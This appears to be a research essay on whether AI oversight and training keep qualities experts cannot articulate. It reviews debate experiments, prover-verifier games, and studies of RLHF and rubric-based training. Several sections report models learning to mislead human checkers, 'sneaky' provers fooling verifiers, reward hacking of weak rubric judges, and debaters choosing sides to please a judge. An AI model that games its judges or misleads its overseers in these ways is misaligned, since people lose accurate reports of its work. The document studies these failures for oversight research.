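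In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said that before approving AI-written changes they cared more about independent reasoning than about tests or explanations. If they behave as they say, a persuasive explanation from the AI won't be enough to get their approval. But the survey relied on self-reports, and respondents may behave differently when they have many changes to review in little time.

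Agents do much better when the standard is already explicit. *Pomona* (2026) describes a trial at Bloomberg in which a system called Pomona submitted 39 small changes. The team accepted 32 of them, 28 without further work. Two-thirds of the submitted changes fixed violations of rules that a program could check.

Some developers are also trying to make the maintainers' broader standards explicit. For the FrontierCode benchmark, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and defined what "mergeable" meant in their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Graders use tests and rubrics, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that failing any essential criterion gives a score of zero. The project shows how much of their judgment maintainers can write down if someone pays for the work, and how long that takes. It doesn't show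 whether a model trained on such criteria would keep the qualities they leave out.

### What happens to the code later

A maintainer who refuses to merge code is only predicting that it would cause trouble. METR couldn't check these predictions because nobody used the rejected code.

Researchers have begun to follow AI-written code after projects accept it, but the results are hard to summarise. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agents differ more from one another than from humans on several measures of quality and maintenance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that conclusions about how long agents' code lasts depend on how researchers measure it.

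A controlled experiment by Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, gives clearer evidence. They removed working functions from real software projects, had AI agents rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the tests for the original behaviour. An agent then tried to make a further change, starting once from the human code and once from the AI code. Since both versions had passed the same tests, a difference in success would show that one was harder to build on.

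Agents did worse when they started from AI-written code than from human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and the largest drop was from 45.2% to 32.0%. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, and 64% of the time that was the human version.

Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the difference. Changes in how the code handled errors or unexpected input made it more likely that only the human version would work. For example, the human version might stop and report a missing value, while the AI version carried on with an empty one. But an AI judge linked only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such changes, and the cause of most of the others is unknown.

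This is good evidence that code can pass its tests and still have a weakness that hardly shows up in standard metrics but makes later work harder. It doesn't show that experts can see the weakness, because Patel and colleagues didn't ask any. AI agents made the later changes, and people might have trouble with different things.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have tested whether ATAM, or any other structured review, predicts later costs better than experts working without one. Simula's experts chose their own criteria, and nobody ran an ATAM review of the four systems. ATAM reviewers look for risks, so researchers would also have to ask them for a cost forecast to compare with the experts' predictions.

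Simula's results give some reason to expect that scenarios would help. The experts' ranking of C was wrong partly because they didn't specify what kind of change they had in mind. But scenarios might not have corrected their high opinion of A, which they expected to handle the kind of modest changes the developers made.

A proper test was very expensive until recently. Simula's four systems and their later maintenance cost just over €200,000 and produced six usable observations. Coding agents could now build dozens of versions of a payment service from one specification. Researchers could randomly assign some architects to conduct a structured review and others to study the designs unaided for the same number of hours. Developers would then make changes neither group had seen, so the reviewers couldn't succeed just by choosing scenarios that matched the test.

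Researchers could run a cheaper version with the pairs of programs from Patel and colleagues' experiment. They would show architects both programs in a pair without saying who wrote them, ask which would be easier to extend, and collect reasons only after recording the verdicts. A second group would see the reasons but not the code. If the verdicts predicted success and the reasons didn't, that would be direct evidence that the reasons left out part of the architects' judgment. In the 454 cases where only one program worked, someone who could spot the human code and always chose it would be right 64% of the time. The architects would have to beat that figure to show that they had noticed more than who wrote the code.

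## What experiments on AI debate have tested

Nobody seems to have compared architects' verdicts with their reasons in this way, but researchers have run many experiments on whether debate helps a judge find the right answer. The researchers know the answer, so they can count how often a judge who doesn't know it chooses correctly after a debate, after a consultancy, and sometimes with no help. People usually judge better after a debate, while results for AI judges are mixed. Almost every experiment used questions whose answers somebody could demonstrate, so they provide weaker evidence about tacit quality than about debate in general.

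### Stories the judge hasn't read

In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, took turns arguing and judging. The judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted from a science fiction story, on average 3.5% of the text in debates. Judges picked the right answer out of two 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The experiments didn't test judges without help, but judges nearly always started out close to 50/50 between the answers.

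Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of judges' errors under consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 argued in place of humans, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers and kept repeating quotations.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of stories with stronger AI debaters, and had a program pick the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments on each turn. This time debate clearly beat consultancy:

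| Judge accuracy | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| AI debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| AI debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI debaters, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This result is encouraging for debate, but it depended on a tool that confirmed whether a quotation came from the story being debated. Khan and colleagues point out that without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not find out. An architect who thinks a design will be hard to change may have nothing comparable to quote.

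Debate lost some information even though every relevant fact was written down. AI judges who read the whole story were right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for those who read a debate about it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern with other texts and models. Debate helped most AI judges who couldn't see the text, but even the weakest judge did better with the text itself.

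All three studies scored judges against an answer key, and the researchers chose questions that made the key reliable. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Khan and colleagues also required those readers to call the answer unambiguous. This makes sense for testing whether judges find the truth, but it excludes the questions on which a sensitive reader might notice something that others miss. If the ending of a story is sentimental and nobody can say why, the key doesn't record it, and ignoring it in a debate doesn't lower the score. So these experiments could not have detected the loss of a quality that nobody can put into words.

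Debate experiments so far have mostly used answers that a debater could support with a quotation, a calculation or a known fact. But researchers can also check judgments that experts can't explain. For example, a biopsy can show whether a radiologist's first impression of a mammogram was right, even if she can't say what led her to it. Researchers could give some judges only the arguments about a mammogram, give others the same arguments plus ratings from several radiologists who saw it for half a second, and compare how often each group was right.

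### When the judge can see the work

The manager choosing a payment service can look at both designs, but he doesn't know what to look for. Experiments in which the judge sees everything the debaters see are closer to his situation, and debate has done less well in them.

Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering the question themselves. Among the weaker judges, GPT-3.5 improved significantly but Gemini Pro 1.0 didn't. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate on the text-only questions.

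Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate does help such a judge. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, gave its reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In consultancy there was no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

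The judges' scores give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
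| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the pairings where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critics were better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges kept checking for themselves. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often stopped checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

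*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case in which a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program was supposed to build a tree of *n* connected points so that the sizes of all its branches, counting the whole tree as one, add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge went through the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic explained the correct minimum and suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

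In another example, a critic correctly said that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, which included a special rule for *n* = 0 that the program didn't contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps by giving the judge a narrow claim to test, which is easier than judging the whole solution. This seems right, and it shows why their results don't easily apply to tacit quality. The judges who failed had treated the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it. But a judge can only treat an unexplained verdict as testimony. If the architect says a design is painful to change and can't say why, the manager has nothing to check except her record.

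Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues don't know whether debate would help with fuzzier work. They hope it can expose a hidden assumption in a research proposal or an inconsistency between two parts of a long text, though both are still flaws that somebody could point to.

### When both answers are wrong

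Most debate experiments give the judge two answers, one of which is right. In practice, two AIs might each propose a payment service that is hard to change, and the best verdict would be to reject both.

Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where a debater or consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. With debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one. But the opponent had to defend the other answer on the list, so whenever the first debater was wrong, the opponent was right.

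Earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako removed that guarantee. The models wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and logic puzzles, and the judge could accept both or neither. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. Judges who saw only the solutions, with no arguments, usually did at least as well as those who read a debate or a consultancy.

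The main problem was that judges accepted bad work. In one comparison on the programming tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote solutions and GPT-5-nano judged pairs of them. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections tends to assume one of them must be right.

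A judge like this would probably do badly at judging tacit quality. If neither payment service has what the architect is looking for, neither debater has a reason to mention it. A lively argument about speed may then convince the judge that one of the designs is good, when an architect reading both could say that she would build neither.

The results may partly reflect weak judges. Both judges, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, are small models, and the later study found clear gains with more capable ones. Better arguments also helped on the harder puzzles. When the debaters used the best of four candidate speeches, the GPT-5 judge's accuracy in one format rose from 72.6% to 80.1%, overtaking consultancy. The debates also often drew attention to badly specified problems and broken tests, which was a benefit that the judges' scores didn't measure.

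### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinions, but an expert comes to a debate with beliefs, some of which are sound even if she can't defend them. If debate led people to abandon such beliefs, that would be a form of distortion.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half held mainstream scientific views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. Each judge gave an answer, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again.

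Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. With consultancy, the mainstream judges lost about seven points and the sceptics gained five. The mainstream judges abandoned about 13% of their initially correct answers after a debate and 36% after a consultancy.

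Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and the 3D printing of organs. They first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and called those who answered correctly *grounded* and the others *erroneous*. Each person then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research into them that decade and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements in three short rounds, and the person, as judge, chose again.

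Among the 92 people who judged a debate in this way, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who heard a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became much more confident.

Grounded judges rarely abandoned a right answer after debate. Of the 29 who had chosen the right specific statement beforehand, only two abandoned it, compared with 11 of 29 in the consultancy experiment. Erroneous judges gained the most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which was still worse than chance. These subgroups were small, and none of the changes within them was statistically significant.

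In another experiment, people watched a debate on one statement and then answered a different question about the same subject. Overall accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing. Grounded judges scored 70.7% on the new question, slightly below their 73.2% on the original one. So it is unclear how far the benefit extends beyond the point debated.

These two studies are good evidence that an opposing debater protects people from being talked out of the truth. But in every debate, one side had facts to defend the true statement. When a quality is tacit, the debater on the right side may have very little to say. The results from judges who heard a misleading consultant may be a better guide to that situation, because nobody gave those judges arguments for the right answer. In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges who began with the right answer changed their minds about 60%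 of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. An architect might hold on to her view of a design better than a member of the public holds on to a belief about masks, but nobody has tested this.

Debate had less consistent effects on the model judges in the study by Carro and colleagues. With no beliefs added, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debate, a drop that could be due to chance, while GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

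The models already knew most of the facts, so the researchers also instructed some judges to hold a correct or an incorrect general belief. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. When judges answered a new question after the debate, accuracy rose from 89% to 96% among those given the correct belief and fell from 15% to 6% among those given the incorrect one. Consultancy moved both groups towards 50%. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised the accuracy of judges given the incorrect belief from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, so some of them may have been following instructions rather than weighing arguments. Still, researchers who use AI judges in place of people can't assume that the two will respond to a debate in the same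 way.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels. Discussing a debate in small groups after watching it made people more confident but no more accurate. Voting seemed to work better than discussion. The researchers simulated majority votes by grouping people who had seen the same debate into threes, and the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it.

Discussion could do harm when every judge on a panel was a copy of the same model. On panels of seven, copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed different models and personas, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. If people behave similarly, a debater citing a panel of architects should choose architects with different backgrounds and have them vote before they talk to one another.

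### Experts, taste and morals

No published debate experiment seems to have used specialists to judge questions from their own field, and none seems to have tested questions of artistic taste, software design or a choice between public policies. The judges have been students, paid members of the public or AI models, rather than the experts whose tacit judgment is at stake.

Carro and colleagues explain that researchers avoid subjective questions because, without a right answer, an experiment could show that a debate changed people's opinions but not that it improved their judgment.

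The closest experiment is an earlier one on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 questions, including whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four AI models each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's view stayed the same. With no right answers to check against, they could instead measure whether a debater was arguing for its own stated view. But this selection may also have removed many of the questions that call for the finest judgment.

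The researchers then described to the model a judge who would probably disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to argue. For instance, a model that put duty above revenge might be told that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. The models tended to choose the side that the described judge would like over the one they had earlier supported. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play this character and was told to be objective.

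Models won more often when they argued for their own stated view. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to rate the one *against* the model's view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. If this holds more widely, a supervisor who scores arguments on clarity and relevance could favour positions that the model would reject. We can't tell from the experiment whether that would be a loss, since nobody knows which moral views were right.

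When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the one who spoke second and so had the last word. Kenton and colleagues had found that taking turns made no significant difference on questions with answer keys. The two studies used different models, but the last word plausibly counts for more when no fact can settle the matter.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) describes a similar set-up for questions on which people have no consensus. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy acts as judge. The judge can declare a tie, so it doesn't have to invent a winner, but there is still no independent standard for its verdicts.

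Medicine would be a good place to test expert judges because later results can show who was right. *BLUEmed* (2026) describes a debate system that looks for errors in clinical notes, but its two experts are AI models, each consulting its own medical source. A third model reads their arguments and the medical evidence they retrieved, then gives the verdict. The designers deliberately withhold the note itself from this judge, so anything odd in the note can affect the verdict only if one of the other models puts it into words.

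## What happens when AI is trained to satisfy stated criteria

In the debate experiments, judges assessed answers that a model had already chosen. During training, the judge's verdicts also change what the model produces next, which creates the risk of selection.

In several experiments, models got better at satisfying a judge while their work got worse in other ways. The judge's stated criteria may have left something out, or the judge may have applied them badly. A better judge would fix only the second problem.

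### A small model of selection

This section uses an illustrative model with invented numbers. Suppose an AI drafts 100 designs for the payment service and a judge picks one. Each design's quality is L + T, where L is the legible part, such as response time, and T is the tacit part, which only the architect perceives. Across the designs, L and T each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is r.

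The highest of 100 random draws from such a distribution averages 2.51, so a judge who measures L perfectly and ignores T gets a design with an L of about 2.51. T changes only to the extent that it is correlated with L, so it averages 2.51r, and the total gain in quality is 2.51(1 + r).

A holistic judge who sees total quality without error gains 2.51 × √(2 + 2r). If L and T are unrelated (r = 0), the gain is 3.55, compared with 2.51 for the judge who considers only L. Choosing on L then leaves the tacit part to chance but doesn't make the designs worse in the architect's eyes. If r is −0.5, perhaps because the easiest way to speed up payments is to tangle the structure, choosing on L lowers T by 1.25.

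| Correlation between L and T | Change in T when choosing on L | Total gain when choosing on L | Total gain for a perfect holistic judge | Noise variance above which the holistic judge does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.25 | 3.76 | 4.34 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 2 |
| −0.5 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 2.51 | 3 |

The last column allows for holistic judges who make mistakes. If a judge perceives total quality plus random noise with variance s, the gain falls to 2.51 × (2 + 2r) / √(2 + 2r + s). This is less than the gain from choosing on L when s exceeds 2 − 2r.

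By the same condition, the reliability of the holistic judge's ratings must be above (1 + r)/2 for that judge to do better than the judge of L. Radiologists' ratings after half a second had a reliability of about 0.31. A judge that inconsistent would do worse than the judge of L if r were 0, but better if r were −0.5. The average rating of nine such judges would have a reliability of about 0.8 and would do better in every row of the table.

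Giving L and T the same variance hides how much the tacit part matters. If T varied only half as much as L and the two were unrelated, a perfect holistic judge would gain 2.80, compared with 2.51 from choosing on L alone, which is hardly worth the extra effort. But if T varied three times as much as L and r were −0.5, choosing on L would leave the company with a worse design than picking one at random.

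Adding L and T assumes that strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. That may be true of many designs, but a translated joke can get every word right and still be worthless because it isn't funny.

The model also assumes that the judge of L never makes a mistake, but a manager might misread a measurement or believe a false one. If noise with variance u affects the manager's view of L, the holistic judge can tolerate much more noise, with variance up to 2 − 2r + 4u, before doing worse than the manager.

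Treating the holistic judge's errors as random hides any consistent bias, which a panel wouldn't average out and training could exploit.

Finally, choosing from a fixed set of designs hides the danger that training could change r. Among designs by human engineers, r may well be positive, because good engineers tend to produce software that is both fast and well structured. But a model trained to raise L may find ways to do so that no engineer would use. The correlation could then disappear or turn negative, so a criterion that worked well for judging people's designs may work poorly for training an AI.

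### Training for a weak judge

Early experiments on training models to satisfy a weak judge used tasks with known answers, so researchers could measure what the judge missed. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they rewarded only correct final answers, the model became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

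Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model with a *prover-verifier game*. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the prover, is told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when helpful and with wrong ones when sneaky. The verifier then trains on a mixture that includes these new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

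Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check. By the end, they were much more accurate than the original model's solutions and as easy to check, but less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

The results depended heavily on how much computing power the verifier had relative to the prover. With a ten-thousandth as much, training was unstable and the prover was neither accurate nor easy to check. Verifiers with a thousandth as much could still be fooled several rounds after the initial one, while those with a hundredth resisted every attack the researchers tried after that round. A verifier as large as the prover didn't work well either, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

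So some of the tax may come from the judge's weakness, though Kirchner and colleagues didn't measure how much. They suggest that a model could reason without restriction and then write a separate proof for the judge. This might avoid the tax in mathematics, where correct answers usually have checkable proofs. It would help less with judgments that are hard to prove, such as an expert's sense that a vase is delicate.

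Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported a worse outcome, in which training made wrong answers more convincing. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's preferences.) They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. Models that imitated human judgments provided the reward for the story answers. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

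Training raised the share of the models' work that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely improved its accuracy. People had three minutes to check an answer about a story and ten to check a program. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one story experiment and from 47% to 70% in the other. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

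The wrong programs also became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). Readability is close to what the architect cares about, and nothing in the training rewarded it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests the poor reward was to blame.

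In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with these experiments. The reward models for the story questions never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only a short extract, which lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. Since it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, it is unsurprising that it learned to give answers that sounded right.

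When Chandna and colleagues corrected this in one of the story experiments and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the models that wrote programs. They point out that a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, so the simple tests might not have caused the loss of readability either. We therefore learn more from the original experiments about a judge deprived of evidence than about explicit criteria.

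### Learning to satisfy a rubric

Developers now often use rubrics to train models on questions that have no single right answer. Each question has its own rubric, which lists criteria and assigns points to each one. A judge model marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of points earned. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give three points for naming the likely cause, two for saying when to see a doctor and one for mentioning side effects. An answer that does only the first two would earn a reward of five-sixths.

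Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues ran the clearest test of this kind of training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then had three leading models grade the answers with the same rubrics, to show where the training judge had gone wrong.

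The weak judge's scores for the model kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Of the criteria that the weak judge counted as newly met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for claims that an answer only implied, and for mentioning the right topic without making the required point.

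These are failures of the judge. To find out what the rubrics left out, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training, both with the rubric and without it. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the new answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

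The likely reason is that about 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether the answer's claims were true or on what it left out. During training, answers became much longer and included more false claims. The researchers didn't change the balance of the criteria to see whether this would prevent the decline, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

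Their results roughly show how much a better judge helps. When the panel rated the medical answers without the rubric, it scored their overall quality 2.26 points lower after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points lower after training with the stronger one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The stronger judge therefore reduced the decline by 58% in medicine and 81% in science. The rubrics probably caused much of the rest, although the stronger judge still made some mistakes. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, and the overall ratings came from AI models rather than doctors or scientists.

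Little of this loss seems to have been tacit. Conciseness, relevance and accuracy are easy to name, and a rubric could deduct points for false claims. But nobody can list every possible fault in advance. A debater wouldn't need such a list and could point to the false sentence, so the result is stronger evidence against rubrics than against debate.

Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on verdicts given without a rubric, so their study also doesn't show that holistic judging would have been better. Training on such verdicts can go wrong too. *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes repairing flawed rubrics before training begins, cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues on reward models that learn from preferences. Gao and colleagues found that training a model against such a reward model eventually lowers the trained model's score on a more trustworthy measure.

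Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the model can't concentrate on a fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a system that revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

Such methods may reduce exploitation without protecting tacit qualities. *Rubric Dropout*, for instance, tests for exploitation by comparing the training judge with a stronger judge that grades the same criteria. If the payment rubric omits whatever the architect dislikes, the two judges could agree perfectly while she found the designs getting worse.

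### Judging stories with and without reasons

In creative writing, even the judge's training depends on taste. Developers can train a reward model to give each story a score, or train it to write out its reasons before choosing. If good writing has qualities that people can't explain, the model that writes reasons might be expected to do worse. Two benchmarks seem to give opposite answers:

| Agreement with people's preferences | *Beyond Correctness*, English | *Beyond Correctness*, Chinese | *LitBench*, English |
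|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that give no reasons | 52% | 53% | 78% |
| Reward models that write reasons first | 67% | 62% | 72% |

The percentages for *Beyond Correctness* are separate averages for the four models that gave no reasons and the three that did, while those for *LitBench* are the best results from each type of model.

*Beyond Correctness* is weaker evidence that writing reasons helps than it first appears. Only one of the three models that wrote reasons scored 81.8% in English. Another scored 57% in English and did no better than guessing in Chinese, at 50%. The models were also trained differently, so writing reasons may not explain the gap between those that did and those that didn't. Two of the models that gave no reasons have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

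*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison. The researchers collected stories from a Reddit forum for responses to writing prompts, and trained models to predict which of two stories had received more votes. Later stories have less time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the later story had more votes. They also balanced the pairs so that a model couldn't do well by always choosing the longer story.

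The best models that only gave a score or named the better story agreed with the votes 78% of the time. Training models to explain their choice before making it lowered this to 72%, although all the models learned from the same collection of stories. But the models that explained their choices learned to do so by imitating GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time. They may have done worse because they imitated GPT-4.1's mediocre judgments, rather than because explaining is harmful.

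The human verdicts also differed. In *Beyond Correctness*, the judges were 11 people who had trained for eight hours on a rubric and shown that they could use it to justify their opinions. Reddit users vote without giving reasons. Writing reasons may help a model predict verdicts that people reached using stated criteria, but make it worse at predicting quick votes. That would explain the results, but nobody has tested it by collecting both kinds of verdict on the same stories.

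*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) also found that models that only output a score did better overall, while models that generate text did better on reasoning tasks. However, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, point out that an AI judge produced most of the verdicts that *Long-form RewardBench* treats as correct.

Chen and colleagues used expert verdicts instead, and tested AI judges with and without a rubric. For seven judges, a rubric raised accuracy on Chinese research reports by 11 to 31 percentage points. On a sample of the stories and other writing from *Beyond Correctness*, the rubric did little harm, but it didn't give the judges taste either. It made almost no difference to six of them and raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by about five points.

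Using a rubric seemed to make judges worse at assessing the content of scientific surveys. All seven judges became less accurate, by up to 18 points. The test covered only 41 topics, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the judges read the same surveys with and without the rubric, and a rubric that distracts a judge from better evidence would produce this result.

AI judges can also have strong preferences that people don't share. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. Human readers preferred the reasoning models' stories 55% of the time, while an AI judge preferred them in 59 of 60 pairs. The judge's preference was partly associated with surface style. A model trained on its preferences would probably learn that style, whether or not readers liked the stories.

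Including "creative" in a rubric may not protect creativity if the AI judge no longer applies the word properly. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two families of models through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Their writing became more predictable, but as judges they barely moved towards preferring predictable stories. However, when asked which of two stories was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic check that the raw models had passed.

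A fairly accurate reward model may still be a poor guide for choosing among many candidates. Fein and colleagues had AI models write 64 stories for each prompt and used their best reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. People preferred the highest-scoring story to the lowest-scoring one only 57% of the time. If the scores measure what readers care about, the two stories should differ greatly. Either the AI stories were all about equally good, or the reward model, which had learned from human stories, had trouble telling AI stories apart.

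### Expert and ordinary readers

Who counts as a good judge of writing also depends on whose taste matters. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American graduate programmes and three AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 expert readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated people compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

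At first, the AI models worked from instructions and examples. Expert readers judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, while general readers preferred it about 57% of the time. The experts agreed with one another moderately well, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.08 for general readers.

Training a model on the general readers' choices would have rewarded prose that experts disliked. This could happen without a rubric, a debate or any stated reasons, so the problem would be the choice of judge. It is the main risk of replacing arguments with preference comparisons when the raters lack expert judgment.

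A rubric might not have helped much, though. The experts tended to dislike passages that a detection program could identify as AI-written, and measurable features of style, especially the number of clichés, explained only about 16% of this link. Penalising clichés would have fixed only a small part of what put the experts off. This is some of the best evidence that expert readers respond to qualities that simple criteria miss, although better criteria might capture more.

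The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. Experts now preferred the AI passage for its writing 58% of the time, and general readers 70% of the time. Experts preferred it for how well it captured the author's style 74% of the time, and general readers 80% of the time. The additional training and the writing typically cost $81 per author.

The model learned from examples, as an apprentice might, so nobody had to explain what made the authors good, and no judge with literary taste had to reward it. For tacit qualities, this may work better than a longer rubric or a more careful debate. A company could similarly train a model on systems that engineers had found easy to maintain for years.

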